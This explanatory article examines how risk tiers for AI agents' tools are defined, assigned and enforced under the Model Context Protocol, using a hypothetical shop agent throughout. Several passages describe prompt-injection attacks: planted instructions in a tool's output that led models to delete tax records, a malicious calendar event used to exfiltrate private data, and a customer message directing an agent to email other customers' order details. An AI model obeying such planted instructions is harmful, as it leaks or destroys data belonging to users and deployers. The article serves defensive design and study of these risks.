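# Risk tiers for AI agents' tools: who assigns them, and what happens when they are wrong

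## What is a risk tier for an agent's tool?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task step by step and acts on other programs. The model itself only produces text, so it needs tools to look up an order, edit a file or pay a bill. A tool is a function the agent can call to read information or act on the world outside the model. A risk tier is a label that ranks a tool by the harm its use could do and sets the safeguards for it. A low-tier tool might run unattended, while a high-tier tool might need a person's approval or be disabled.

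OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a typical scheme. Developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating triggers an automatic response, such as pausing for extra checks before a high-risk function runs or handing over to a human.

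These ratings matter more as agents do more. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools. In that analysis, tools that directly change something in the outside world rose from 27% of tool usage to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools. One looks up orders, one emails customers and one issues refunds. The lookup tool's author has labelled it read-only, but each lookup also overwrites the email address on the customer's record with whatever address the request contains. Nobody at the shop has read the tool's code.

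### How an agent calls a tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which servers offer tools to AI applications. The server is the program that offers the tools, and the client is the part of the AI application that calls them. In Model Context Protocol (2025), the revision that introduced labels for tool behaviour, an exchange runs like this:

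1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its list of tools.
2. The model, which now has the list, selects a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with those inputs.
4. The server runs the function and returns the result, which the client passes to the model.

When a customer asks where a parcel is, the shop's model requests the lookup tool and supplies an order number. The model reaches the order database only through the client, which can stop or question any call before it leaves the application. Most of the safeguards attached to a tier apply at this point.

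The client gets its information about a tool from the definition that the server sends. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, a definition contains a name and an input schema, and can include a plain-language description and a set of annotations. The description is mainly for the model, which uses it to decide whether the tool fits the request. Annotations are labels that the server attaches to its own tools for the client, for example to indicate that a tool only reads data. A remote server's code stays on the server, so the client has only the author's account of what the code does.

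### The four annotations

Four annotations describe a tool's behaviour. The table shows what each one means, the value a client should assume if the author omits it, and the kind of decision it can inform.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | Possible client response when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool reads and changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
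| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, and do not only add | True | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The values for destruction and repetition matter mostly for tools that can change something. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the official C# library, defines a read-only tool strictly, as one that does not create, update or delete data "in any system". The shop's lookup tool is not read-only by this definition because it overwrites a field, however minor that field may seem.

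By default, a client should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may make destructive changes, may do further damage if repeated, and may reach outside its own system. A client that follows these defaults will therefore treat a tool with the most caution unless its author explicitly claims that it is safer.

Honest tool authors can still disagree about how to set `destructiveHint`. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. OpenAI's *Define tools*, a guidance page, instead tells tool authors to set the hint to true when a tool can cause outcomes that are irreversible or hard to reverse. The shop's email tool adds a message and deletes nothing, so its author could defend "false" under MCP's wording, but the value should be "true" under OpenAI's because the message can't be unsent.

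The specification calls all of these labels hints because nothing in the protocol checks them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog, this worried reviewers of the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to keep the labels, require clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. This works for a display name, where a false value does little damage, but it works badly for `readOnlyHint`, which is mainly used to justify skipping a prompt. Skipping the prompt only makes sense if the client believes the label.

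The vocabulary is still limited to four hints. The changelog for the July 28 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists extensive changes to sessions and message handling but none to the hints. The protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group, chartered in April 2026, is considering whether to add more.

Tool developers use the existing labels unevenly. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 1,856 tools, all with a name and a description but only 325 with annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a higher share from a larger census. Of 98,291 tools from reachable remote servers in the official MCP registry, 74% had at least one of the four hints. But a single publisher supplied 45% of those tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls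 to 52.8%. A destructive label counts only if the tool is not also marked read-only, and just 3.1% of all the tools met that condition, so a client that asked for approval only when it saw such a label would hardly ever ask.

### What a tier controls

A tier has an effect only if some program acts on it. In Anthropic's Claude, the owner of a business account can restrict what a connector (a link to an outside service) may do. The settings page groups the connector's tools by type, such as read-only tools and write or delete tools. The owner sets each group or single tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members cannot override the choice. Given the information available, a shop owner could reasonably allow the read-only group and require approval for the rest. The lookup tool, grouped as read-only, would then keep overwriting email addresses without asking for approval.

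ChatGPT's developer mode, which connects the chatbot to any MCP server, applies a similar rule by default. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, the application respects `readOnlyHint`, treats every tool without it as a write action, and asks the user to confirm writes. The user can let an approval stand for the rest of a conversation, so one approval can cover many calls.

The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool use for audit. A deployer (whoever connects a tool to a working agent) can also use tiers to decide how closely a person reads that log. The shop might review every refund at the end of the day but only a sample of the lookups.

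In practice, many applications do much less than this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default path of an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits. Thirty-two had no approval step, seven prompted before ordinary calls, one let a language model decide, and one, OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, decided from the annotations. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool destructive changed nothing. Operators can switch approval on in many of these products, so the counts describe only the default settings.

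### Description, judgement and safeguard

Describing what a tool does, judging how much harm it could do, and choosing a safeguard are separate tasks, but people often use a single label for all three.

A description is a factual account of what the code does. The lookup tool reads orders and overwrites an email address wherever anyone installs it. The tool author is usually best placed to know this. MCP's annotations are descriptions in this sense, because they describe behaviour and don't estimate damage.

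The amount of harm depends on where the tool runs. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports on a workshop where about 140 experts discussed how to classify agent tools. Participants came up with seven approaches, including sorting by function, access and risk, and NIST notes that a risk-based scheme "will depend on deployment conditions". For example, the same refund tool is a modest hazard at a bookshop but a serious one at a jeweller's, so its developer cannot judge the risk for both.

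The choice of safeguard also depends on practical matters such as cost, speed and who is available to approve actions. Of two shops that consider refunds high-risk, one might hold every refund for a manager's approval, while the other caps the amount and checks the log each evening.

Problems arise when software chooses a safeguard directly from a tool's description, without assessing the risk. A client that skips the approval prompt for every read-only tool in effect treats reading as harmless. Reading often is harmless, but a lookup tool that changed nothing would still expose names, addresses and purchases. How much that matters depends partly on which other tools the agent has.

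The distinction also affects what needs to be fixed. The shop's lookup tool has a false description, which a more careful approval policy won't correct. If the shop had instead rated refunds low-risk because it sold paperbacks, and then started selling laptops, the description would still be accurate but the judgement would be out of date.

### What a wrong tier costs

Under-classification means giving a tool a lower tier than its possible harm warrants, which lets the agent act unsupervised when it shouldn't. Suppose someone gives the shop's agent another customer's order number and their own email address. The lookup tool runs without an approval prompt and changes the customer's stored address. The client logs the call as an ordinary lookup, and the shop sends its next message about that customer's orders to a stranger.

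Yao and colleagues tested what can happen when nothing blocks a harmful call. They built a small notes server, connected it to agents through four developer kits with default settings, and asked each agent to delete a note called "old draft". The list of notes the server returned contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records as well, an attack known as prompt injection. Four of the five models obeyed in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. All five were low-cost models, so the rate is weak evidence about stronger ones. The more general result is that when the server labelled its delete tool destructive but did nothing else to protect it, all 180 attempts to delete the tax records succeeded. An under-classified tool likewise leaves the model's own judgment as the only barrier.

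Over-classification means giving a tool a higher tier than its possible harm warrants. The immediate effect is delay. If the shop required approval for a harmless lookup tool, an employee would have to click before the agent could tell anyone where a parcel was. Blocking the tool would prevent the agent from doing its most common job.

Over-classifying a tool can also make people less careful over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands, as the company acknowledges. Better evidence comes from a test that used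 commands known to be dangerous. The developer site Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 of these commands, and that the share they stopped fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. Still, if the decline is anywhere near that steep, over-classifying one tool weakens the protection on the others, because an employee who has just approved forty lookups is less likely to notice a fraudulent refund.

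Yao and colleagues measured the trade-off. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs a call would run with no enforced approval. If every application prompted the user unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive, that share would drop to 5.4%. But users would also get more prompts for tools that aren't destructive. Among tools that an automated filter had flagged as risky but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which a destructive tool is labelled as safe. The shop's lookup tool has the same problem, and a cautious default doesn't help because the tool's author has filled in the label.

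### Why compare older safety fields?

Makers of medical devices, aircraft and cars have ranked software by the harm it could do for decades. The medical standard IEC 62304 uses software safety classes A to C, with C the most serious. Aircraft developers assign development assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E, and carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest. These ranks decide how much work a developer must do to show that the software is safe, so a lower rank saves money. The three industries have long experience of disputed ranks, gamed ranks and outside review, while agent tools have little such history. The comparison is limited because a pacemaker or a flight computer changes slowly and has a named manufacturer who is responsible for it. An MCP server's list of tools may change at any time, and Anthropic warns that custom connectors can link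 Claude to services Anthropic has not verified. The shop's lookup tool could get new code overnight and keep its name and read-only label, and the protocol would not require anyone to rate it again.

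## Should a tier attach to the tool, the call or the session?

A deployer sets a tool-level tier before the agent starts work, and the tier then covers every use of that tool. A call-level tier also depends on the inputs, so a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund can get different tiers. A session-level tier depends on what else the agent has done, or could do, in the same run, such as one conversation with a customer.

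Tiers for the tool, the call and the session depend on information that becomes available at different times. When the shop installs its refund tool, it has only the tool's definition. It learns the refund amount when the model fills in the inputs, and what a lookup returned only after the lookup has run. More precise tiers therefore come later and leave less time for review.

### What published schemes measure

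Five criteria recur in published schemes: whether anyone can undo the action, how much it affects, how sensitive the data is, whether the tool reaches outsiders, and what privileges it needs. The schemes combine them differently.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, studied how software picks a handful of tools from a large library for the agent to choose from. They rated 6,108 tools from two research collections on a five-level rubric covering scope, reversibility and data sensitivity.

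| Level | What qualifies | Tools at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1, safe | Reading only, with no side effects or sensitive access | 3,765 |
| L2, low | Minor reversible actions, or access to personal data that is not sensitive | 1,996 |
| L3, medium | Access to sensitive data, or lasting writes | 206 |
| L4, high | Irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions | 135 |
| L5, critical | Large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy | 6 |

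About 94% of the tools fall in the lowest two levels. If working agents had a similar mix, a deployer could require approval for only a small minority of tools. But the figure is rough, because three language models did most of the rating from names and descriptions alone, and a human who re-rated a sample often chose a different level.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use three tiers and ask whether an action is irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfers value. When a tool falls between two tiers, they choose the higher one, reasoning that too high a label only adds an authorisation step, while too low a label can expose a dangerous capability. This argument holds best where software performs the authorisation, because each extra prompt to a person uses up some of their attention.

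*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) also uses three tiers. Low-risk actions are mostly reads, medium-risk actions make bounded changes, and high-risk actions include logging in, sending messages out and running dangerous code.

All three schemes would rate sending an email high, but they differ on tools that only read data. Li and colleagues' scheme puts a tool that fetches a customer's medical record at L3 because the data is sensitive. The two three-tier schemes would normally rate it low because it changes nothing, so their ratings would not reflect the harm of exposing the data.

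Li and colleagues' scale has a different weakness. L3 covers both reading sensitive data and making lasting changes, which call for different safeguards. A shop might restrict where the agent can send sensitive data, but back up anything the agent can overwrite. The shop can't tell from the label alone which safeguard it needs. Some participants in the NIST workshop wanted to combine several classifications instead, and the agency's write-up includes a grid that does so. The grid's columns show whether the agent can only read, can write within limits or can write freely, and its rows show whether the agent's environment is trusted. A research agent that reads the open web and one that reads only company documents both have read-only access, but they are in different rows.

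### One tool at several tiers

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) assigns a risk tier to each call rather than to the tool. The tier reflects how reversible the call is and how much it can affect. In the study, a small language model hands difficult steps to a stronger one, and the tier of the proposed action helps determine when.

| Tier | Kind of call | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads only | Search the calendar for a range of dates |
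| R1 | Reversible, low-impact change | Draft an email without sending it; add a private event |
| R2 | Change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Email someone outside the organisation; move a meeting and notify the guests |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Delete a recurring event; delete emails in bulk |

The same tool can appear in several rows. A narrow search is R0, but according to Younesi, a call to the same tool could reach R2 or R3 if its inputs made the search a bulk export.

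The study offers little evidence that these tiers improve results. Younesi compared the system with and without its risk information, keeping the share of steps handed over the same. Both versions completed 82.7% of 52 test tasks. Wrong actions at R2 or above made up 3.8% of steps with the risk information and 5.8% without it, a difference of one step. Younesi therefore claims no benefit from the risk features.

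The argument for call-level tiers is largely that a tool-level label has to describe the worst thing the tool can do. In *SEP-1862*, a formal proposal to change MCP, GitHub employee Sam Morrow (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete. The tool's author has to label it destructive, so a cautious client asks for approval even when the agent only wants to read. Under the proposal, the client would send the intended inputs to the server before the call, and the server would return labels for that specific operation. A read request would be labelled read-only, and the tool's original label would remain as a fallback.

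This would reduce unnecessary prompts, but the server would still write the label, and it could label the shop's lookup tool read-only every time the client requested one. A simpler remedy is to split `manage_files` into one tool that reads and another that deletes, each with an accurate fixed label. That works when the risk depends on the type of action, but less well for refunds, where the risk depends on the amount.

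The July 2026 revision of MCP also helps with call-level checks. A tool that pauses mid-call to ask the user for confirmation no longer has to hold a connection open (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the same announcement, the database company Supabase welcomes being able to confirm a query that would delete data. The check can use the call's actual inputs, but the tool's author decides which inputs require confirmation.

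### Why a session can be riskier than its tools

Model Context Protocol's March 2026 blog post discusses a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three read private data and send it out, because language models can't reliably tell planted instructions from the user's. Researchers demonstrated the attack with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Because people often combine tools from several servers, the post calls the risk "a property of the session".

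The shop's agent has all three capabilities even if every label is accurate. Customers' messages are untrusted content, the lookup tool returns private data, and the email tool sends text to outsiders. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel and adds an instruction to email them the details of ten other customers' orders. The agent would leak those details through ten lookups and one email, none of which looks unusual on its own.

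Limiting the number of risky tools doesn't necessarily prevent this. Li and colleagues tested a filter that normally allows at most one tool rated L3 or above in a list of five. A list with a web search at L1, an order lookup at L2 and an email tool at L4 would meet that limit and still provide the full combination.

A session-level rule can target the combination. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the client treats the session as tainted and requires approval for any action that could send data out. How useful this is depends on the agent. A coding assistant that mostly reads its own company's files may only occasionally open a web page, so the rule would rarely interrupt it. The shop's agent starts every session with a message from a stranger, so it would need approval for every email it sends.

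Iyer and Babu instead hide dangerous tools until the agent needs them. Their system keeps an email tool out of the agent's list until a trusted step, such as a check on the recipient, has authorised its use. Text that the agent reads cannot count as authorisation. In their benchmark, this stopped planted instructions from triggering the high-risk tools they targeted. The protection failed when an attacker could forge the authorisation. Iyer and Babu also assign tiers to one tool at a time, which they acknowledge misses risks that arise from a sequence of individually harmless steps.

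### Proposed annotations and their status

A client can't recognise the dangerous combination from MCP's four existing hints. None marks private data, and `openWorldHint` is true both for a web search, which brings untrusted text in, and for an email tool, which sends data out. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a proposed `egressHint` that would mark tools that can send data out. A `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

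A broader proposal, SEP-1913, would label both tools and the results of calls, with labels including sensitive data, private data and signs of malicious activity. Sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall. If one lookup returned a public product page and the next returned a home address, the session would count as sensitive until it ended. This rule is easy to enforce and hard to circumvent within a session, but an agent that runs for days would probably reach the highest level early and stay there.

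None of these proposals has reached the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four active draft proposals, including SEP-1862 and SEP-1913. The group it charters can only make recommendations.

The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains. Each session covered a connection to only one server, while the dangerous combination often spans several, so the client has to keep track of the whole conversation with or without protocol sessions. The revision also makes tool-level rules easier to enforce, because requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header. A company's gateway can therefore block a tool without reading the rest of the message.

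More labels would not solve the problem of trust. The March post distinguishes between proposed annotations that are hints, which stay useful when some servers get them wrong, and those that are contracts, whose value depends on their being true. It argues that contracts belong in systems that can enforce them. By that test, an `egressHint` of "false" from an unknown server is worth little compared with a network rule that blocks outgoing traffic.

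### Scoring a whole agent

Some organisations want one rating for an entire agent, for example to decide how much testing it needs before release. Adding up the ratings of its tools can place an agent with many low-risk tools above one with a few high-risk tools. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes weights for agents at financial institutions: 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data, 1 for one that reads outside data, 2.5 for one that makes reversible changes and 5 for one that makes irreversible changes. With these weights, a plain sum gives 12 points to an agent with 24 internal lookup tools and 10 to an agent with two tools for wire transfers.

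Narayanan and Nagaraj recognise that long lists of harmless tools can dominate a sum, so they limit the effect with this formula:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × min(S, 20)

S is the sum of the tool weights. I is the agent's potential impact, from 1 to 10, and A is its autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. The maximum score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the most serious tier. Those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

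The formula still scores the harmless agent higher than the one that can make wire transfers, if the two have the same impact and autonomy. Both sums are below the limit of 20, so the lookup tools contribute 4.8 points and the wire transfers contribute 4.0. The limit takes effect only above 40 internal lookup tools, which then count as much as four irreversible tools.

Impact and autonomy can reverse the order. The wire-transfer agent scores higher if its I × A is at least 2 points greater, and in practice the gap would probably be much larger. The ranking would then be right because a person had judged the impact correctly, even though the tool score alone would give the wrong order.

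The number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier, although the paper claims it never can. An agent with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 5 starts at 27.0, in Tier 2. Eight internal lookup tools add 1.6 points and move it to Tier 1. The claim is true for an agent with very low impact. One of the paper's examples has 60 read-only tools and scores 9.2, well inside Tier 3.

The formula can also rate an agent too low. An agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1 scores at most 14 and stays in Tier 3, however many irreversible tools it has. The rating is low because a person approves every action, so it would no longer apply if the organisation used it to justify dropping those approvals.

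Iyer and Babu's weights of 0, 1 and 4 for low-, medium- and high-risk tools work better in the original example, where the 24 lookup tools score 0 and the two wire transfers score 8. But nine medium-risk tools would still outrank the two transfers. Comparing agents by their most dangerous tool first, and counting tools only to break ties, would avoid both problems.

None of these methods detects a dangerous combination. With Narayanan and Nagaraj's weights, the shop's tools add up to 10.5 if the lookup tool counts as read-only and the other two as irreversible. Reclassifying the lookup tool as a reversible write adds only 0.8 points to the agent's final score. The score doesn't account for the agent's ability to read private data and email it to a stranger.

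### The three levels in the shop

The table shows how the shop might apply each kind of tier. The $50 limits are illustrative.

| Tool | Tool-level tier | Call-level tier | Session-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Low, if the shop believes the label | High if the request contains a different email address from the customer's record | Require approval to look up a second customer |
| Email | High, because nobody can unsend a message | Low to the address on record, high to any other | Require approval after the agent has read private data |
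| Refund | High, because the tool can pay out large sums | Low up to $50, high above that | Require approval once refunds total more than $50 |

With tool-level tiers alone, an employee must approve every email and refund, while the mislabelled lookup tool runs without approval. Call-level tiers remove most of those approvals, but if the lookup tool has already replaced the address on record with the attacker's, the email rule treats an email to the attacker as low-risk. This resembles the forged authorisation that defeats Iyer and Babu's system. The call-level rule for lookups would prevent this attack, but the shop has no reason to write that rule for a tool it believes is read-only.

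The session-level rule for refunds catches a customer who asks for ten refunds of $40 to stay under the limit. It misses the same customer making one request in each of ten sessions, so the shop would also need a running total for each customer.

### Fixed tiers or tiers computed at run time

Fixed tiers take little work, and anyone can review them before the agent runs. An auditor can read the list and check whether the client followed it. For an organization with three tools, that may take an afternoon.

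A fixed tier has the disadvantage of ignoring the task. In one of Li and colleagues' two collections, ranking by relevance alone gave higher-risk tools 2.6% of the places on the agent's list when the task didn't need them, and the filter cut that to 1.0%. But when the task did need one, the filter also cut the share of lists that included a suitable higher-risk tool from 66% to 40%. An agent whose list lacks the tool it needs may fail or try another way to do the job.

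Some run-time tiers are easier to review than others. A rule that refunds above $50 need approval takes effect during the call, but the shop can write and test it beforehand. A tier estimated by a model is harder to check. Tatsat and Shater trained a classifier to predict from a language model's internal activity, just before it acts, whether its next action is low, medium or high risk. Its predictions were less stable than those of a companion classifier that predicts whether the model needs a tool. The training labels also came from groups of keywords, so the classifier learned to reproduce a fairly crude fixed scheme.

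According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, while businesses want more labels than MCP offers. The most defensible arrangement for a deployer who needs approvals is to give each tool a fixed tier based on its worst plausible use. Any run-time check can raise that tier, but only a rule that the deployer wrote, based on inputs the client can see, should lower it. Under a similar principle in Younesi, a model's confidence in a call never counts as permission to make it, and the application's own policy can always require a person to confirm.

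## Who assigns tiers to agent tools today?

Few tools get their tier from one named person. Whether a call runs unattended usually depends on several parties: the author who labels the tool, the directory that lists it, the deployer who configures the agent, the user who answers the prompts and, increasingly, a second AI model that judges each call. These parties have different information, and most of them benefit from a lower tier. The gains in the table are inferred from each party's position, not measured.

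| Assigner | What it knows | What it cannot see | What it gains from a low tier | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool author | What the code does | Where the tool will run, and alongside which other tools | A product that interrupts people less | The author, who may lose a directory listing |
| Directory | What the author submits, and how the tool behaves on a test account | Later changes to a remote server, and each deployer's circumstances | A larger and smoother catalogue | Mostly the author, whose tool the directory can remove |
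| Deployer | Its own data, spending limits and mix of tools | The code of a remote tool | Less staff time spent on approvals | The deployer, to its customers and regulators |
| End user | What they want done | Side effects that the prompt leaves out | A finished task sooner | The user for their own files, the employer for harm to others |
| Model that judges calls | The request and the exact inputs of the call | The tool's code, and anything missing from the transcript | Nothing, though its vendor gains a faster product | Whoever switched it on |

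### Tool authors

A tool author's labels become the tool's risk tier whenever a client acts on them, as Claude and ChatGPT do. MCP itself has no penalty for a false label.

Server authors can also make the server pause a call and ask the user, through the client, to confirm it. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no such confirmation (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). When the client can't relay the question, most of the servers that request confirmation either run the call anyway or accept a flag that the model can set itself.

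Relaying servers' questions more reliably would change little by itself, because few servers send any. Yao and colleagues calculate that if every client could relay them, the share of tool and application pairs with no enforced approval would fall by only four percentage points, to 56.7%. Clients could do far more by prompting the user for every tool that isn't labelled as safe, whether or not the server sends a question.

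### Directories

A directory can refuse to list a tool whose labels are missing or wrong. Anthropic's checklist for connector authors requires every tool to have a title and the applicable hints, and the hints set the tool's permissions in Claude. Read-only tools can run without the user confirming each call, but destructive tools always need confirmation. Authors must mark a tool destructive if it modifies or deletes data, so the shop's lookup tool, which overwrites a field, should need confirmation every time. The email tool's author could again defend marking the destructive hint "false", because the tool only adds a message.

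Anthropic won't list any tool that accepts both read and write requests, such as a catch-all `api_request` tool with an input that selects the method. The author has to split it into a read-only tool and one or more write tools, ideally with separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. Explaining the difference in the description isn't enough.

Every submission also goes through an automatic scan for policy compliance. Anthropic then lists the connector under a "Community" label by default. It may select listings that look highly useful to Claude users for "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. A little-used connector with dangerous tools may therefore never get that test. Tools run the same way in Claude under either label, so a read-only hint can remove the prompt even if no reviewer has tried the tool.

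Anthropic's directory policy makes developers responsible for accuracy. Their descriptions must precisely match what each tool does, and they must supply a test account with sample data. Anthropic reviews software at submission and afterwards, and developers who don't fix problems can lose their listing. In an earlier FAQ, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing annotations, the most common cause. An automated check can easily detect a missing annotation, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many submissions had false ones.

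OpenAI's *Plugins*, the documentation for tools listed in ChatGPT and Codex, requires more of tool authors. They must set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` correctly and submit a detailed justification for each. OpenAI says incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection. A tool qualifies as read-only only if it has no side effects and is safe to retry. Anything that sends data outside the current environment counts as a write, so the shop's email tool does too. Reviewers can dispute specific claims in the written justification, and OpenAI verifies each developer's identity, so it knows which person or business supplied the labels.

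Neither directory normally accepts tools that transfer money. Anthropic's ban on software that executes financial transactions for users would probably cover the shop's refund tool. The shop could still connect the tool on its own, but it would have to rate its most dangerous tool without help from a directory.

### A disputed label

An anecdotal, one-sided account on OpenAI's forum shows how an author and a directory can disagree over a tool's labels. According to the rejection notice that Hyunje_kim quotes in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, one or more labels didn't match the tool's behaviour. The notice also instructed the developer to set every hint to "true or false (not null)". It evidently didn't identify the tool, because the developer had to work out which one was at fault.

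The likely cause was a tool labeled read-only that created a session on the company's own servers. Hyunje_kim planned to relabel it as a non-destructive write that stays within the company's systems. Someone apparently involved in the review process conceded in a reply that `openWorldHint` isn't well defined, and suggested using it for effects that someone other than the current user can see, such as a Slack message.

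Another developer, ManuelDario, got different advice in *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, which describes five rejections and asks about a tool that creates or retrieves a link to a payment page. The reply recommended setting `openWorldHint` to true for any tool that connects to an outside service. The hint for a tool that updates a user's private calendar through an outside service would therefore be "false" under the first reply and "true" under the second.

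The second reply also recommended labeling the payment-link tool read-only, although creating something in an outside system counts as a write under OpenAI's guidelines. Neither thread records the reviewers' final decision. If the accounts are accurate, an honest author who knows what the code does may still have to guess which label the directory requires.

### Deployers

Deployers know what their agents are for and what a mistake would cost. Their schemes differ mainly in what they rate.

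Stanford's *Know Your Risks* rates whole AI systems as low, moderate or high risk, according to the data they handle, what they can do and how independently they operate. Stanford requires a rating before deployment and expects the system's owner to keep reassessing it. A high rating adds human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested off switch. The owner must also report the proposed use to whoever is responsible for the data.

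The levels overlap because a system belongs to a level if it has any of the features listed there. An agent that works on health records but makes only easily reversible changes fits both low and high. Presumably the higher level applies, but the owner has to infer that. Stanford also lists actions that should need a person's approval, including external communications, spending, deletions and updates to official records. That list would cover all three of the shop's tools, provided the shop knew that the lookup tool changes customer records.

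AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends controls for each tool. A tool or MCP server should become available to agents only after a documented security review. The deployer then enters it in a registry with a fixed version, a classification of its data and the date the review expires. High-risk operations that change data need a person's approval before they run.

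AWS describes five stages of maturity. In the least mature organisations, the agent uses its own reasoning to decide what it may do. At the next stage, organisations have a shared list of tools, but it works only if reviewers are disciplined. By the fourth, a gateway outside the agent checks every call against a written policy and blocks any the policy doesn't allow. AWS warns against registries that exist only as documents, because agents can still use tools that nobody has reviewed.

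The expiry date is the most useful part of this scheme for the shop because it forces another review even if nobody has reported a change. Pinning the version helps less with a remote tool, because its operator can change the code without changing the definition that the client receives.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers organisations a way to rate agents they have built themselves. The organisation scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, among them reversibility, data sensitivity and authority to act. A single 3, or full autonomy, makes the agent high risk. If the highest score is 2, the agent is medium risk, and a low rating requires a 1 on every dimension.

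Apart from the framework's separate rules on autonomy, the highest score on any dimension sets the tier, so one person's view of one dimension can determine it. The framework also averages the scores, which Liu and colleagues say helps to separate low from medium, but under their rules the average can't change the result. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension averages exactly 1, and any higher score already decides the tier.

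Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently, and one of their examples is open to dispute. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, yet give them a 1 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory agents. On their scale, agents with full authority to execute transactions score 3, which would move the example from medium to high.

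The change would affect which controls apply. Controls for medium-risk agents include an off switch and closer monitoring, while those for high-risk agents include third-party validation and may include board approval. An organisation that scores its own agent therefore also decides whether an outsider will check it.

Dayos, a business-automation company, rates types of request rather than tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos scored each type of internal IT ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

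| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the person who filed it; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

People at Dayos assigned the tiers, but the agent helps classify each incoming ticket by judging its urgency and complexity. The boundaries between tiers aren't always obvious, because granting an access request is in Tier 1 but normally changes somebody's permissions, which is a Tier 3 action. If the agent misclassified a ticket, it could act alone where Dayos intended it to do nothing.

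### End users

A user asked to approve a tool call knows what they meant to ask for, which no label can record in advance. But their approval often covers later calls too, which may in effect lower the tier of those calls. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for the session, and approval of a shell command (a text instruction to the computer) can become permanent for a project.

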